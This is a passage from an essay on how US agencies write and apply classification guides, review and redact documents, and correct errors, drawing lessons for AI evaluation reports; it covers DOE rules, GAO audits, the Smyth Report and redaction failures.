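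Quist also argued for weighing the benefits of disclosure against the risks. The nuclear criteria require this, while the ten defense analyses leave out public benefit. AI evaluators would do better to copy the nuclear criteria, because they publish reports so that outsiders can judge claims about a model. A drafter who asked only what an attacker could learn from a report would withhold most of it. The nuclear criteria don't assign weights, though, so the director still has to decide how much public discussion justifies a given increase in risk.

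The rule gives the director a starting point by listing six areas presumed to be Restricted Data and fourteen presumed unclassified. These presumptions apply "generally", which is defined to mean that they usually hold but not necessarily in every case, and that anyone arguing for a different result has to begin from them. Several subjects have both a protected area and an open one, which often differ in the amount of detail.

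| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Producing nuclear material | Details of the critical steps or components | General descriptions and the theory of operation |
| Explosive yield | Yields of specific weapons in military use | The yield range of a US test, such as "less than 20 kilotons" |
| Properties of materials | Behavior under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapons | Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure |
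| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors don't share or need | Civilian power reactors |
| Weapon safety | Vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorized use | The fact that weapons have safety features |

The other open areas include basic science, magnetic confinement fusion, uranium and thorium ores, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and the types of waste that come from making the weapons. The mere fact that any material is present at a named Energy Department site is also presumed unclassified.

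Information about the civilian reactor fuel cycle is generally open, but uranium enrichment technology isn't, because a country could use it to make weapons material. A drafter who marked civilian nuclear power as unclassified without an exception for enrichment would declassify one of the most sensitive subjects in the field.

### High fences around narrow areas

The presumptions date from a period when the Energy Department was trying to keep less information secret. In 1995 a National Research Council committee published *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification Policy and Practice*, which the department had requested in connection with the cleanup of contaminated nuclear sites. The committee advised the department to build high fences around narrow areas, which meant strictly guarding a small, sharply defined body of information and reducing or ending protection for the rest.

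Protecting only a narrow set of details makes practical sense because guards, safes and trained reviewers cost money, and people who see trivial information marked secret every day may stop taking the markings seriously. The main difficulty is drawing the boundary correctly. If it is too narrow, outsiders may be able to work out the protected details from the unprotected ones, so this approach depends on careful rules about which facts can be released together.

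The department acted on a good deal of the advice. Technical experts reviewed its nuclear guidance in the Fundamental Classification Policy Review, led by Albert Narath, a former head of Sandia National Laboratories. In 1997 they recommended releasing some information and protecting some of the rest more strongly. At the end of that year the department issued the original version of Part 1045, with written criteria, prohibitions and a way for the public to send in suggestions and complaints. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the committee, because Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had already begun an openness campaign in 1993. The fourteen open areas reflect the committee's idea of a narrow fence, but its idea of a higher fence is less visible in the rule, which uses the same three levels as other classified information.

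When the Department of Energy (2018) rewrote its 1997 rule, it moved the criteria and presumptions to new sections and no longer required a separate written justification for each exception to the presumptions or an annual report. It explained that the director would justify any exception anyway while going through the criteria, and that only one person had asked for the annual report since 1997. The second reason is fair, but the deletions also leave outsiders with less evidence of how often officials depart from the presumptions. The department also deleted the section on its Openness Advisory Panel, which had ended in 2006 when the Secretary abolished its parent board.

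Part 1045 did not change in July 2026. A proposed measure would have made it expire in 2031, but the department withdrew the measure on July 9 after receiving objections, so it never took effect, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The online Code of Federal Regulations showed a notice of recent changes to Part 1045 that month, which could mislead a reader, but its contents list for July 13 has no expiry section.

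The measure would not have changed the criteria or presumptions even if it had taken effect. The Department of Energy had planned for most of the affected rules to expire after one year, but chose five years for Part 1045 and a few others because they help protect its staff, facilities, materials and information. It could still bring back the expiry date, because it published the same text as an ordinary proposal on the same day.

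### One fact at two levels of precision

The yield presumptions let officials publish a range for a test while protecting a weapon's exact yield. The trailer shows how a drafter might choose such a range.

Suppose the new filters last 41 days in continuous use and the old ones lasted 20. Congress and allied governments want to know whether the new filters are worth buying. The Army sends replacements one to three days before the installed filters wear out, and anyone near the road can see the delivery.

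An enemy who sees one delivery and knows the exact figure can expect the next one between day 38 and day 40, and so has to watch the road for three days. If the Army says only that the filters last "at least 30 days", the enemy has to start watching about day 27 and doesn't know when to stop. If the Army publishes a range of 30 to 60 days, the enemy has to be ready to watch from day 27 to day 59. That is 33 days, 11 times as long as with the exact figure. The buyers still learn that the new filters last at least 50% longer than the old ones.

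The official can write this as two entries:

| Element of information | Level | Declassification date |
|---|---|---|
| The statement that the filters last "at least 30 days" | Unclassified | None |
| Any other statement of how long the filters last | Confidential | When the Army stops using this filter, or June 30, 2036, whichever comes first |

An open statement of "at least 40 days" would be true and would impress buyers more, but it would give the enemy nearly all of the protected information. The open statement should also stay the same from one report to the next. If the Army changed it to "at least 35 days" without changing the filter, readers would learn that the first figure was lower than it had to be.

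Other details can also reveal the exact figure. If the filter's total capacity is 41 million liters and a public brochure lists the trailer's output as a million liters a day, anyone can divide the first number by the second and get 41 days. The drafter would have to protect the capacity, or at least the combination of capacity and daily output.

Even then, an enemy who sees several deliveries about 41 days apart can work out the filter life without any document. The Army could prevent this by varying the delivery dates. If it can't vary them, the detail fails the ability-to-protect analysis, and the official should list the exact figure as Unclassified.

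## How reviewers apply a guide and how its errors are corrected

Reviewers usually had no part in writing the guide they use, and they have to work out how its entries apply to a specific sentence in a document. The U.S. Department of Energy allows only trained and appointed people to do this. Most of its rules for this work are in one order, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), which the department still cited as its policy in 2022.

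Suppose an engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory writes a one-page report on replacing the security cameras around a storage building.

### Who reviews the report

A report can require a review even if the engineer doesn't suspect that it contains a secret. A new document in a classified subject area, such as "safeguards and security," needs a review if it might contain classified information. UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, tells its staff that everything in such an area needs one, even unclassified information. If the engineer adds a paragraph after the review, UCOR treats the result as a new document that needs another review.

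The report goes to a derivative classifier, an employee who knows the subject and holds a written appointment. The appointment lists the subject areas she may judge and whose documents she may review. She can't delegate this authority, and anyone standing in for her doesn't acquire it. She takes training before the appointment and every two years afterwards. If she misses a retraining, she loses the authority until she completes it, and if she still hasn't completed it after another 90 days, she loses the appointment.

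At headquarters, candidates take a one-day course and an exam, followed by a separate test in each area they want to cover. The Department of Energy gives them set sentences and paragraphs. For each one, the candidate must state the level, the legal category, any handling restrictions and the declassification instruction, and cite the topic that supports the answer. A classifier with broad authority must pass more than 30 of these tests, which cover nearly 50 guides. Classifiers repeat the tests for their areas every four years.

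The Pentagon has let many more people classify documents derivatively. In 2006, any of its more than 1.8 million people with security clearances could potentially do so.

### Matching passages to topics

The classifier compares each passage with the guide. The topics in this table are invented.

| Passage in the report | Topic in the guide | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory will replace the cameras around Building 9 | The fact that a site uses cameras: Unclassified | Unclassified |
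| No camera covers the north corner of the fence | Location of a gap in camera coverage: Secret until the site closes the gap or June 30, 2036, whichever comes first | Secret |
| Four guards watch the monitors at night | Number of guards on a shift: Confidential until June 30, 2040 | Confidential |
| The new cameras cost $90,000 | Cost of commercial security equipment: Unclassified | Unclassified |
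| Heat from a new method of recovering plutonium from scrap confuses the old cameras | None | Ask for help |

She then writes the level in front of each passage, which is called portion marking. The Energy Department requires this for documents that contain only National Security Information, but not for documents that contain Restricted Data. If the plutonium passage is Restricted Data, she may mark only the report as a whole. A colleague who later wants to reuse the sentence about the cost would then have to look it up in the guide again.

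The first page also lists her name and position, the guide's short title and date, and a declassification instruction. If several instructions apply, she uses the one that lasts longest. Without the plutonium passage, the report would stay classified until June 30, 2040, even if the laboratory closed the gap in the fence next month. Anyone who doubts her decision can use the title to find the guide and check how she read it.

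She also has to watch for combinations. The Energy Department splits what the Pentagon calls classification by compilation into two cases, which she has to mark differently. In an *association*, particular facts together reveal something, and if she marks portions, she has to mark each of those facts at the level of the combination. In a *compilation*, a large number of similar items becomes sensitive because of how the author selected or arranged them, or because the set is complete. She can't portion mark a compilation, and it has to carry a notice that other classifiers may not use it as a source.

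That notice exists because classifiers sometimes copy markings from an earlier document instead of consulting a guide. The department allows this for emails and for National Security Information outside the classifier's own subjects. In other cases, a classification officer, who runs a site's program, has to approve it. For National Security Information, the earlier document must have portion markings and be less than 25 years old. Copying saves time, but if the first classifier made a mistake, the second one repeats it without seeing the guide entry.

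### When no topic fits

The plutonium passage is outside this classifier's subject area, so she needs a colleague whose appointment covers the production of nuclear material. Suppose he finds no topic either. Under section 1045.135 of the Code of Federal Regulations, he can't decide from his own sense of the danger, even if he knows more about plutonium than anyone else at the laboratory. The question goes to the official who manages Restricted Data for the agency, in case that official knows of another guide. If not, it goes to the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification. (The 2014 order gives the director both jobs within the department.)

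The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it doesn't, the director applies the criteria for new nuclear information and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. The decision then goes into a guide where appropriate, so that the next classifier finds a topic for the information.

In the meantime, the laboratory has to protect the report as at least Secret Restricted Data. That protection continues if the director misses the deadline, so a slow answer has the same effect as a decision to keep the information secret. Ninety days would also be a long wait for an AI company that wants to publish a system card on the day it releases a model.

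If a guide doesn't cover an item of National Security Information, an authorized official makes an original classification decision and reports it to the director within ten working days. The order sets no 90-day limit on making that decision. If two guide entries conflict, the classifier asks the classification office and follows the stricter entry until the office answers.

If no current guidance covers a piece of nuclear information, a classifier may use a topic in a cancelled guide only to show that the information is unclassified, not to classify it.

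### Reasonable mistakes

A classifier who marks a document wrongly must not face a penalty if she acted within her authority and interpreted the guidance reasonably. The department punishes knowing, willful or negligent misclassification. Its examples include classifying without authority and skipping a required review, and it expressly excludes legitimate disagreements about what an entry means. Under the nuclear rule, punishments range from a reprimand to criminal penalties.

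Without this protection, the classifier would have good reason to mark every doubtful sentence Secret. A leak is likely to attract attention, but hardly anyone investigates a sentence about fence cameras that was marked Secret when it could have been marked Confidential.

The protection also affects who has to fix a mistake. A vaguer entry has more reasonable readings, so it is less fair to blame the person who chose one, and the remedy is to rewrite the entry. But someone still has to judge afterward whether a reading was reasonable, and a nervous classifier may not want to rely on that judgment.

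### How often reviewers get it wrong

The most detailed outside check of Pentagon documents is *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices that work directly under the Secretary of Defense. Nobody knew how many classified documents the Pentagon held, so GAO couldn't draw a random sample, and its results can't be generalized to the whole department.

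| Finding | Documents | Share of the 111 |
|---|---|---|
| GAO questioned a classification decision | 29 | 26% |
| At least one marking error | 93 | 84% |
| No proper identification of sources | About 47 | 42% |
| Improper declassification instructions | About 28 | 25% |

The last two counts are calculated from GAO's percentages. In its summary, GAO gave 92 documents with marking errors instead of 93, which makes no practical difference. The auditors counted 213 marking errors in total, an average of more than two per document with errors.

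The 29 questioned decisions matter more than the marking errors, but they are less certain to be errors, because GAO had no authoritative answers to check them against. Most of GAO's questions were about officials treating similar information differently within the same document, or classifying information that might not meet the criteria. GAO looked only at classified documents, so it couldn't have found any that officials had wrongly left unclassified.

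The Energy Department's figures look far better than the Pentagon's, but the two sets can't be compared directly. The Center for Effective Government, summarizing GAO's companion report, gives 20 misclassified documents out of 12,000 that the department reviewed from 2000 to 2005, or one in 600, against roughly one in four at the Pentagon. The Energy Department was checking its own work and counted confirmed errors, while GAO was an outside reviewer and counted documents whose classification it doubted.

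There are still reasons to think the Energy Department did better than the Pentagon. It had extensive guides and inspected its sites regularly. At the Pentagon, 8 of the 19 organizations GAO studied didn't cover fundamentals such as the basic markings in their training, and 14 didn't test whether people had understood the training. GAO was less sure that the Energy Department would keep up its record. beSpacific's *GAO Reports Address Government Document Classification* quotes GAO's warning that a change in responsibility for oversight in October 2005 had created uncertainty.

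ISOO, the classification system's oversight office, also inspects agencies and reviews samples of their documents. Its director told Congress in 2004 that the amount of information classified without good reason was growing. At the same hearing, a senior Pentagon official estimated that half of the department's information might be overclassified, including both information classified at too high a level and information that needed no protection. She didn't present a sample to support the estimate.

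Pentagon organizations were supposed to inspect themselves too, but 11 of the 19 didn't. Ten made "staff assistance visits", in which visitors explain the requirements and tell local commanders about problems without writing an official report. ISOO officials told GAO that these visits didn't count as inspections, and Pentagon officials replied that they hadn't known that.

#### A reviewer without authority

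The Energy Department's system also depends on people knowing who is allowed to review. In the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022), inspectors confirmed an anonymous complaint that an employee at Los Alamos National Laboratory had reviewed documents without being appointed as a derivative classifier. A manager had shown the employee an unofficial list with their name on it, and the employee had taken a course that qualified people to classify only emails.

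Los Alamos found five documents that the employee had reviewed. Authorized reviewers rechecked them and concluded that the employee had marked all five correctly. The inspector general found no leak, but found that the classification office had too few staff, a problem the Energy Department had first reported in 2017. The laboratory's reviews of its own decisions also drew on too narrow a set of documents. Its online system gave authors a list of authorized reviewers, but documents for internal use didn't have to go through it.

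#### Several reviewers, one passage

The second review at Los Alamos was a small test of whether two reviewers agree, and they agreed on all five documents. That is too few to say much about agreement, but the reviewer without the training got all five right, which raises a small doubt about whether the training is needed.

Results from the Energy Department's certification tests would come close to measuring how consistently people can apply a guide, at least under exam conditions. Many candidates judge the same passages with the same guide, and the graders know the intended answers. In the five years before its 2022 report, the department graded 2,679 of these tests, taken by more than 700 headquarters classifiers and declassifiers. It didn't report how many candidates passed or which passages they disagreed on.

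### Telling a vague entry from a careless marking

A wrong marking can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. The camera report can illustrate four of them.

- The classifier leaves the guide's title off the front page. This is a **marking error**, and a checklist or better training would prevent it. The 42% of GAO's documents that didn't properly identify their sources had this kind of fault.
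- She marks "No camera covers the north corner" as Unclassified. The topic plainly says that the location of a gap is Secret, so she has **misread a clear entry**.
- The report says "the north corner needs a better camera". One classifier decides that this gives away a gap, and another decides that a poor camera still covers the corner. Both readings are reasonable, so the **entry is vague**. The drafter could reword the element as "any stretch of fence where cameras are missing or work poorly".
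- The classifier applies a topic correctly, but the laboratory has since published the number of guards on each shift. The **entry is out of date**.

The 29 decisions GAO questioned could include any of the last three. If an official marks a fact Secret on one page and leaves it unmarked on another, the guide's entry may be vague, or the official may have pasted the two passages from sources that disagreed. The documents with poor source information make the cause harder to find, because nobody can look up an entry without knowing which guide the official used.

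Some Pentagon classification guides may have contained out-of-date entries in 2006. Seventeen organizations estimated that they had 2,243 guides in total, and two others couldn't give a number. More than half of the 2,243 were tracked and updated at least every five years, but the rest may not have been. The Navy and Marine Corps kept a paper copy of each of their roughly 1,100 guides but didn't check centrally whether the guides were current.

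The easiest way to find the cause of an error is to give about ten reviewers the same passage and the same guide. If they split five to five, the drafter should rewrite the entry. If nine agree, somebody should talk to the tenth. If all ten agree and the specialists think they are wrong, the entry's wording doesn't match what the drafter intended, or circumstances have changed since it was written. An AI company with a draft guide and a few old evaluation reports could run this test in an afternoon.

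The Energy Department's yearly checks are more like an audit. Each site reviews a statistically representative sample of its classified documents and a comparable number of unclassified documents from classified subject areas, so reviewers can find missed secrets as well as needless markings. The site reports the number of errors by type, including overclassification, underclassification and wrong declassification instructions. Headquarters staff also visit each site every four years and check a sample themselves.

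### Challenges and appeals

The Energy Department encourages and expects anyone with access to challenge a marking they think is wrong, and it forbids retaliation against people who do. Challengers can try to settle the matter with the local classifier first or write directly to the director of the Office of Classification.

If the engineer argues that the number of guards shouldn't be Confidential because visitors can count them through a window, that is a challenge to the guide, since the classifier applied the topic correctly. The difference between challenging a guide and challenging how it was applied matters most when another agency holds the document and the information is nuclear. That agency can normally reconsider only how its reviewer applied the guidance. If the challenge is to the topic itself, the agency has to send it to the Energy Department, although the Pentagon shares responsibility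 for information on the military use of nuclear weapons.

What happens next depends on the legal basis of the information.

| Stage | National Security Information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| First answer from the Energy Department | Within 60 days, or a notice giving a later date | Within 60 days |
| Appeal inside the department | To the head of its environment, health, safety and security office | To the same official |
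| Appeal outside the department | To the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel | None |

Someone who challenges the classification of National Security Information can go straight to the interagency panel after waiting 120 days for a first answer or 90 days for an answer to an internal appeal. If someone challenges a Restricted Data marking at an agency other than the Energy Department and gets no answer for 180 days, the appeal goes to the Energy Department's Office of Classification. The Energy Department decides what counts as Restricted Data and also hears the final appeal, whether or not the other agency answers.

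Only people with access to the information can use this procedure to challenge its classification. Anyone can propose declassifying information by sending in a description of it, but an outsider who has seen neither the guide nor the document may find it hard to describe what should be released.

Challenges seem to matter more than their modest procedure suggests. In its 2022 report, the Department of Energy said that its declassification decisions typically begin with a challenge from someone who uses the guides. Users see every day which entries make no sense and know the subject well enough to explain why.

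### Changes between revisions

If the engineer wins, the department announces the change in a memo or bulletin. The Pentagon's interim memoranda have to be added to a guide within a year, but these notices have no stated deadline for being added. If nobody revises the guide until its next five-year review, classifiers may have to consult two documents for several years.

A site's classification officer has 60 days to pass new guidance on to the classifiers, but must distribute it as soon as possible if it raises the protection of some information. The difference is sensible because a late upgrade could lead to a leak, while a late downgrade usually only wastes effort. Under the 60-day limit, a classifier may keep marking the number of guards Confidential for two months after the department has declassified it. Officers who have written more detailed guides for their own sites get 90 days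 to propose matching changes.

### The five-year reviews

President Obama created the Fundamental Classification Guidance Review in Executive Order 13526. Agencies that make original classification decisions must check at least every five years that their guidance is current and accurate. ISOO's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* says the review should ensure proper classification and speed up declassification by avoiding overclassification. Agencies completed rounds in 2012 and 2017. They received instructions for the third round in December 2021, and ISOO (2023) posted their final reports. The next round is due by 2027.

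A review can add guides as well as remove them. According to the National Archives, the 2012 round led the Justice Department to create five guides for its Criminal and National Security Divisions. Before that, reviewers there presumably relied on something else for the same information.

In 2022, the Energy Department checked its 3,374 topics on National Security Information and found very little to change.

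| Result of the Energy Department's 2022 review | Number |
|---|---|
| Guides recommended for cancellation | 1 |
| Guides merged or replaced | 0 |
| New guides needed | 0 |
| Topics recommended for a longer period of classification | 12 |
| Topics given a shorter period | 0 |
| Topics recommended for a new exemption from automatic declassification | 6 |
| Topics recommended to lose an exemption | 2 |

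The changes in the table affected at most 20 topics, or about 0.6% of the total. Eighteen of the 20 moved toward more secrecy. The number of guides rose from 123 to 128 during the period, which the department attributed to its regular revisions.

The department would probably explain such a quiet result by saying that it revises guides all the time and settles problems as they come up, which may well be right. It also reported that it had carried out all the recommendations from earlier rounds.

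But the way the department ran the review made it likely to find few problems. The department asked the main author of each guide to check its topics, and formed working groups when the authors raised issues. An author can easily miss a vague entry, because the author already knows what it means. The classifiers who had argued over the entry would have been better judges, but the department asked users for their views only as needed.

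On the form, agencies also had to report how many topics had their classification period lengthened or shortened, but not how many they had declassified or reworded. They also had to state whether each guide contained a "precise statement of each element of information that requires protection". The Energy Department gave a single "Yes" for all its guides.

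## How a protected report is turned into a publishable one

Suppose the laboratory wants to publish the engineer's report on the security cameras because other sites are about to buy cameras too. The passages on the gap in the fence and the number of guards are classified, and headquarters has now ruled that the passage on recovering plutonium from scrap is Restricted Data. The laboratory can delete the three protected passages, rewrite them in more general terms, or move them to a separate classified document.

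### Deletion, rewriting and the classified addendum

The table shows what readers would see after deletion and after rewriting.

| Original passage | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No camera covers the north corner of the fence | [deleted] | The laboratory checked which parts of the fence its cameras cover |
| Four guards watch the monitors at night | [deleted] | Guards watch the monitors at night |
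| Heat from a new method of recovering plutonium from scrap confuses the old cameras | [deleted] | Heat from other equipment confuses the old cameras |

Deletion suits documents that already exist, especially old ones. A historian who requests a 1962 memo wants the original text, and a reviewer who reworded it would misquote its author. Readers can also see where text was deleted and appeal for its release, but the same gaps show an adversary where the secrets are.

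Rewriting works better when the author is still available and readers care about the information more than the exact words. The other sites would learn from the right-hand column that heat can confuse a camera, which is useful to a buyer. If the guide has an Unclassified statement for the subject, the author can copy it. Otherwise the author writes a new sentence, which a reviewer must also check. The third rewritten sentence still reveals that something near the cameras gives off heat. Readers also can't tell that anything is missing unless the author adds a note, and they can't appeal an omission they don't know about.

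The third method is to put the protected matter in a **classified addendum**. Under section 1045.130 of the Code of Federal Regulations, authors should do this with nuclear information when it is important to give the public as much as possible, or when it would make the document easier to handle. The engineer would put the three passages in an addendum marked Secret Restricted Data and leave nothing protected in the main report. Colleagues without a clearance could then read the main report straight away, and nobody would have to lock it in a safe.

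The engineer has to plan an addendum before starting to write, and so needs to know in advance which details are protected. A guide can list them. The main report must also make sense on its own. If the heat problem is the main reason for replacing the cameras and the engineer puts all of it in the addendum, readers without access have to take the conclusion on trust. A general sentence about heat in the main text would help, so an addendum usually involves some rewriting too.

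### Bracketing and cutting

When the public requests a document, the U.S. Department of Energy treats deciding what to remove and removing it as separate jobs. Attachment 8 of its 2014 order describes the procedure. A reviewer first marks the protected portions with brackets, parentheses or boxes, which is called bracketing. A preparer then removes the marked portions.

The reviewer has to place the brackets so that nobody can reconstruct the protected information. If she brackets only the word "Four" in "Four guards watch the monitors at night", the gap will be about four letters wide, and among the numbers from two to ten only four, five and nine have four letters. A reader could then narrow nine possibilities to three. The attachment therefore lets her include unclassified words in a bracket if leaving them visible would reveal the classified ones, and here she should bracket the whole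 sentence. She may not bracket harmless text nearby unless it is so entangled with the classified words that nobody could separate them.

Some of the smaller rules prevent mistakes that are easy to overlook:

- On paper, reviewers bracket in erasable pencil, so that a second reviewer can change the brackets. On a screen they can use any method that is reversible.
- If a reviewer writes the number of a guide topic beside a passage, the number goes inside the bracket. Someone who had a released copy of the guide could otherwise look up what the missing passage was about.
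- The legal reason for withholding a passage stays outside the bracket if the department intends to release it.
- If another agency has bracketed something, the reviewer copies its brackets exactly and doesn't expand them.

The preparer copies the bracketed document, cuts the bracketed portions out of the copy and destroys the pieces as classified waste. She then crosses out markings that no longer apply, such as "Secret" at the top of the page, and labels the result as a redacted version. If the original had a report number, the redacted version gets a new one so that the two aren't confused. Another person has to compare the redacted version with the bracketed document.

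If the department needs an electronic copy, the approved method is to scan the cut-up paper and save it as a PDF. This way, the preparer removes the words before a computer makes the file. The department also allows redaction software, but only for producing the paper version.

When a member of the public has requested the document, the preparer must also show how much she deleted at each place, if technically feasible. This lets a reader tell a missing word from a missing page, but it also reveals how long a missing word is. The rule on reconstruction has to take priority here, and the easiest solution is to bracket more than one word.

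Two people judge the content before anything is cut. A derivative classifier or declassifier at the site brackets the information they judge to be classified, and the Office of Classification at headquarters confirms or changes the brackets, consulting other agencies if necessary. Headquarters then names the official responsible for each refusal and the legal exemption that applies. If the request was made under the Freedom of Information Act, the document goes back to the site, where staff look for unclassified information that the law also lets them withhold. Finally, the department puts the redacted version in OpenNet, its public database.

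### Who may remove Restricted Data

The classifier who judged the camera report can't produce the public version herself. Section 1045.150 bars derivative classifiers from removing Restricted Data, or its markings, from anything meant for the public. They have to send the document to the Energy Department, whose authorized officials review it and take out the nuclear portions. The Defense Department may do this for information on the military use of nuclear weapons. In either case, officials must use classification guides to decide which portions to remove.

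The rule is looser if the new version stays inside the government. The 2018 revision of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a classifier remove the nuclear passages herself under certain conditions. The Energy Department made this change after consulting other agencies.

| Purpose of the new version | Who may remove the Restricted Data | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Authorized Energy Department officials | They use classification guides |
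| Use inside the government | A derivative classifier for Restricted Data | Her own agency produced the document, each portion has its own marking, and an authorized person reviews the result |

The portion-marking condition would stop her if she marked the camera report only as a whole. Removing the plutonium passage leaves ordinary National Security Information, so a classifier also has to mark every portion and add a declassification date.

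It makes sense to review a report more strictly for publication than for internal use, because nobody can collect the copies once it has been on a website for an hour. If a reviewer misses a nuclear detail in an internal version, only people with clearances see it, and the agency can collect the copies.

### Prepublication review at the Pentagon

The Department of Defense reviews documents before publication. Its *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) requires this prepublication review for any official information that concerns military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to the department. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review carries it out. *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) sets out the detailed procedure and limits which documents must go to that office. These include a general's speech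 on a sensitive topic and a paper with technical data that may be militarily critical. The parts of the department can clear less sensitive material themselves.

The author's own organization must first approve the text, checking that it contains nothing classified and that an adversary couldn't combine it with public information to work out something protected. The organization then submits the full, final version to the review office, which doesn't accept drafts, outlines or notes. An abstract published before the paper needs its own clearance, and the paper must still go through review afterwards.

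| Material | Minimum time before the author needs it |
|---|---|
| Speeches and briefings | 5 working days |
| Papers and articles | 10 working days |
| Technical papers | 15 working days |
| Manuscripts and books | 30 working days |

These periods bind the author but not the office, which may take longer to review a complex text or one that other agencies have to see. The office may also return a text unreviewed if the author sent it too late. A technical paper therefore needs at least three weeks, plus the time its author's organization takes to approve it.

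The office can clear a text, clear it with optional corrections, clear it "as amended", which makes the changes binding, or refuse clearance. Red brackets mark what the author must delete, and the reviewer supplies replacement wording where possible. If the author ignores the amendments, the clearance is void. The author has 60 days to appeal an amendment or a refusal.

An author who gets replacement wording can publish a readable paper instead of one with gaps where text was deleted. But a reviewer who never worked on the subject may be writing technical sentences under the author's name, so the author has to check that the new wording is still true.

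The Pentagon's process also differs from the Energy Department's classification review by combining a security review, which looks for protected information, with a policy review, which checks that the text doesn't conflict with the policies or programs of the Pentagon or the government. Authors might not be able to tell whether a deletion was made for policy or security reasons. The Pentagon limits this risk for its students and faculty by clearing their work even if they disagree with official policy, as long as they describe the policy accurately, reveal nothing protected and don't jeopardize the department's interests. The last condition is vague enough to weaken this protection.

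Former employees also have to use the process, because they signed nondisclosure agreements that don't end when they leave. The Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024), a memorandum the deputy secretary issued in November, covers what current and former staff write in their own time.

### Why declassified doesn't mean cleared

Declassification only settles whether a document still needs protection as a national secret. The government can withhold a document from the public for other reasons, even if it was never secret.

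Even if the Energy Department declassifies every passage in the camera report, someone still has to check it for other sensitive information. The $90,000 price may come from a confidential bid, and the manufacturer could object to its publication. The description of the cameras may include technical data that companies need a license to export. The report may also contain the engineer's home phone number. A classification guide for security equipment wouldn't list most of this.

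The Department of Energy also warns newly cleared employees not to treat a document as declassified just because the declassification date on its cover has passed. An authorized declassifier has to review it before it can be considered for release. The authority to declassify is separate from the authority to classify, though one person may hold both.

Release also covers more than publishing. Under the 2014 order, public release includes posting a document on an open website, showing it in a briefing that members of the public attend, or giving it to Congress.

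### The Smyth Report

The US government faced all these problems in August 1945, when it published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb. In 1944, while the work was still secret, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it. The government released the account on August 12, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and Princeton University Press published it as a book that September under the title *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

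Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could decide wisely about the bomb only if they were informed, and that scientists would have to explain it to them. Groves also wanted to give scientists wording they could safely repeat, because thousands of them were about to return to universities, where people would ask about their war work. In his foreword, he wrote that the book contained all the scientific information the government could release for the time being, and warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties.

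Groves's office had written rules for what the book could include. In outline, a fact had to be important for understanding the project as a whole, or to be of real interest and help to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, once they learned that the project had succeeded;
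- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- a group of 15 people, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Officials who classify weapons today still ask how much time a rival would save, but few of their rules are as concrete as the last condition. Reviewers who disagree about whether a leak would cause "serious damage" could still argue usefully about whether 15 people would need more than a year. The second condition accounts for what other countries learned on August 6, that a bomb was possible. After that, there was little point in still hiding some facts that had been worth hiding in July.

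The rules kept out much about how the bombs were designed and made. The book describes bringing two pieces of uranium or plutonium together by firing one at the other, but doesn't mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. It also leaves out the metallurgy of plutonium and the material of the barriers that separated uranium isotopes. Smyth told his readers that secrecy had affected the details and the emphasis. Rebecca Press Schwartz argued in her 2008 Princeton dissertation on the report that secrecy greatly affected how the public saw the bomb. Much of the physics was already public, while the chemistry and engineering were mostly secret, so people came to see the bomb as an achievement of physicists.

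The drawback of writing an open account from the start is that readers can't see where material was left out. Black bars in a redacted report show that it is incomplete, but Smyth's book had no visible gaps, and most readers probably assumed its emphasis matched the actual project's.

#### One sentence about reactors

One omission that caused a dispute concerned the first large reactor at Hanford, Washington, which shut itself down within about a day of starting up in September 1944. The reaction produced xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons so strongly that the chain reaction died out. The engineers could fix this only because they had built in room for extra uranium. A country that built a reactor without that room would have had an expensive failure.

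By the usual account, the government's August version of the report had a sentence about fission products poisoning a reactor in this way, but the Princeton edition left it out. American readers later noticed that a Russian translation, published in early 1946, included the sentence.

Critics of the deletion could argue that it made things worse. The sentence had been one of thousands in a long technical report, and anyone who compared the two editions would now see which one the Americans regretted publishing. The argument in favor is that the book reached far more readers than the August version, and that the deletion did no harm if nobody compared them.

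The Russian text doesn't show whether the translators compared the editions or worked only from the August one. Soviet intelligence also had sources inside the Manhattan Project, so Moscow may already have known what the sentence revealed. But the case suggests that once a detail has appeared in an official publication, removing it from the next edition marks it as sensitive, so the reviewer should consider leaving it in.

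### How redactions fail

Reviewers can choose the right passages to remove and still reveal them. The simplest failure is to draw a black box over text in a PDF, which leaves the words in the file, where a reader can copy them. In 2009 the Transportation Security Administration posted an airport screening manual redacted this way. In January 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, did the same in a court filing, and reporters learned from the covered text that prosecutors accused him of lying about sharing polling data with a Russian associate.

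In a 2011 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER*, Timothy Lee measured how often text remains in a file after someone draws a box over it. He ran software over about 1.8 million documents from PACER, the online archive of the US federal courts, and found roughly 2,000 with boxes that looked like redactions. In 194 of them, about one in ten, the text was still there. His software looked only for boxes drawn in the file, so the rate doesn't apply to scanned paper, where this mistake can't happen.

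In its 2005 guide *Redacting with Confidence*, the National Security Agency told staff to delete the protected words in the word-processing file, replace them with meaningless filler, and only then create the PDF. The Energy Department achieves the same result by cutting the words out with scissors.

#### The width of the gap

Deleting text leaves a gap as wide as the text was. In most typefaces, letters have different widths, so someone who knows the typeface can test which words would fit the gap.

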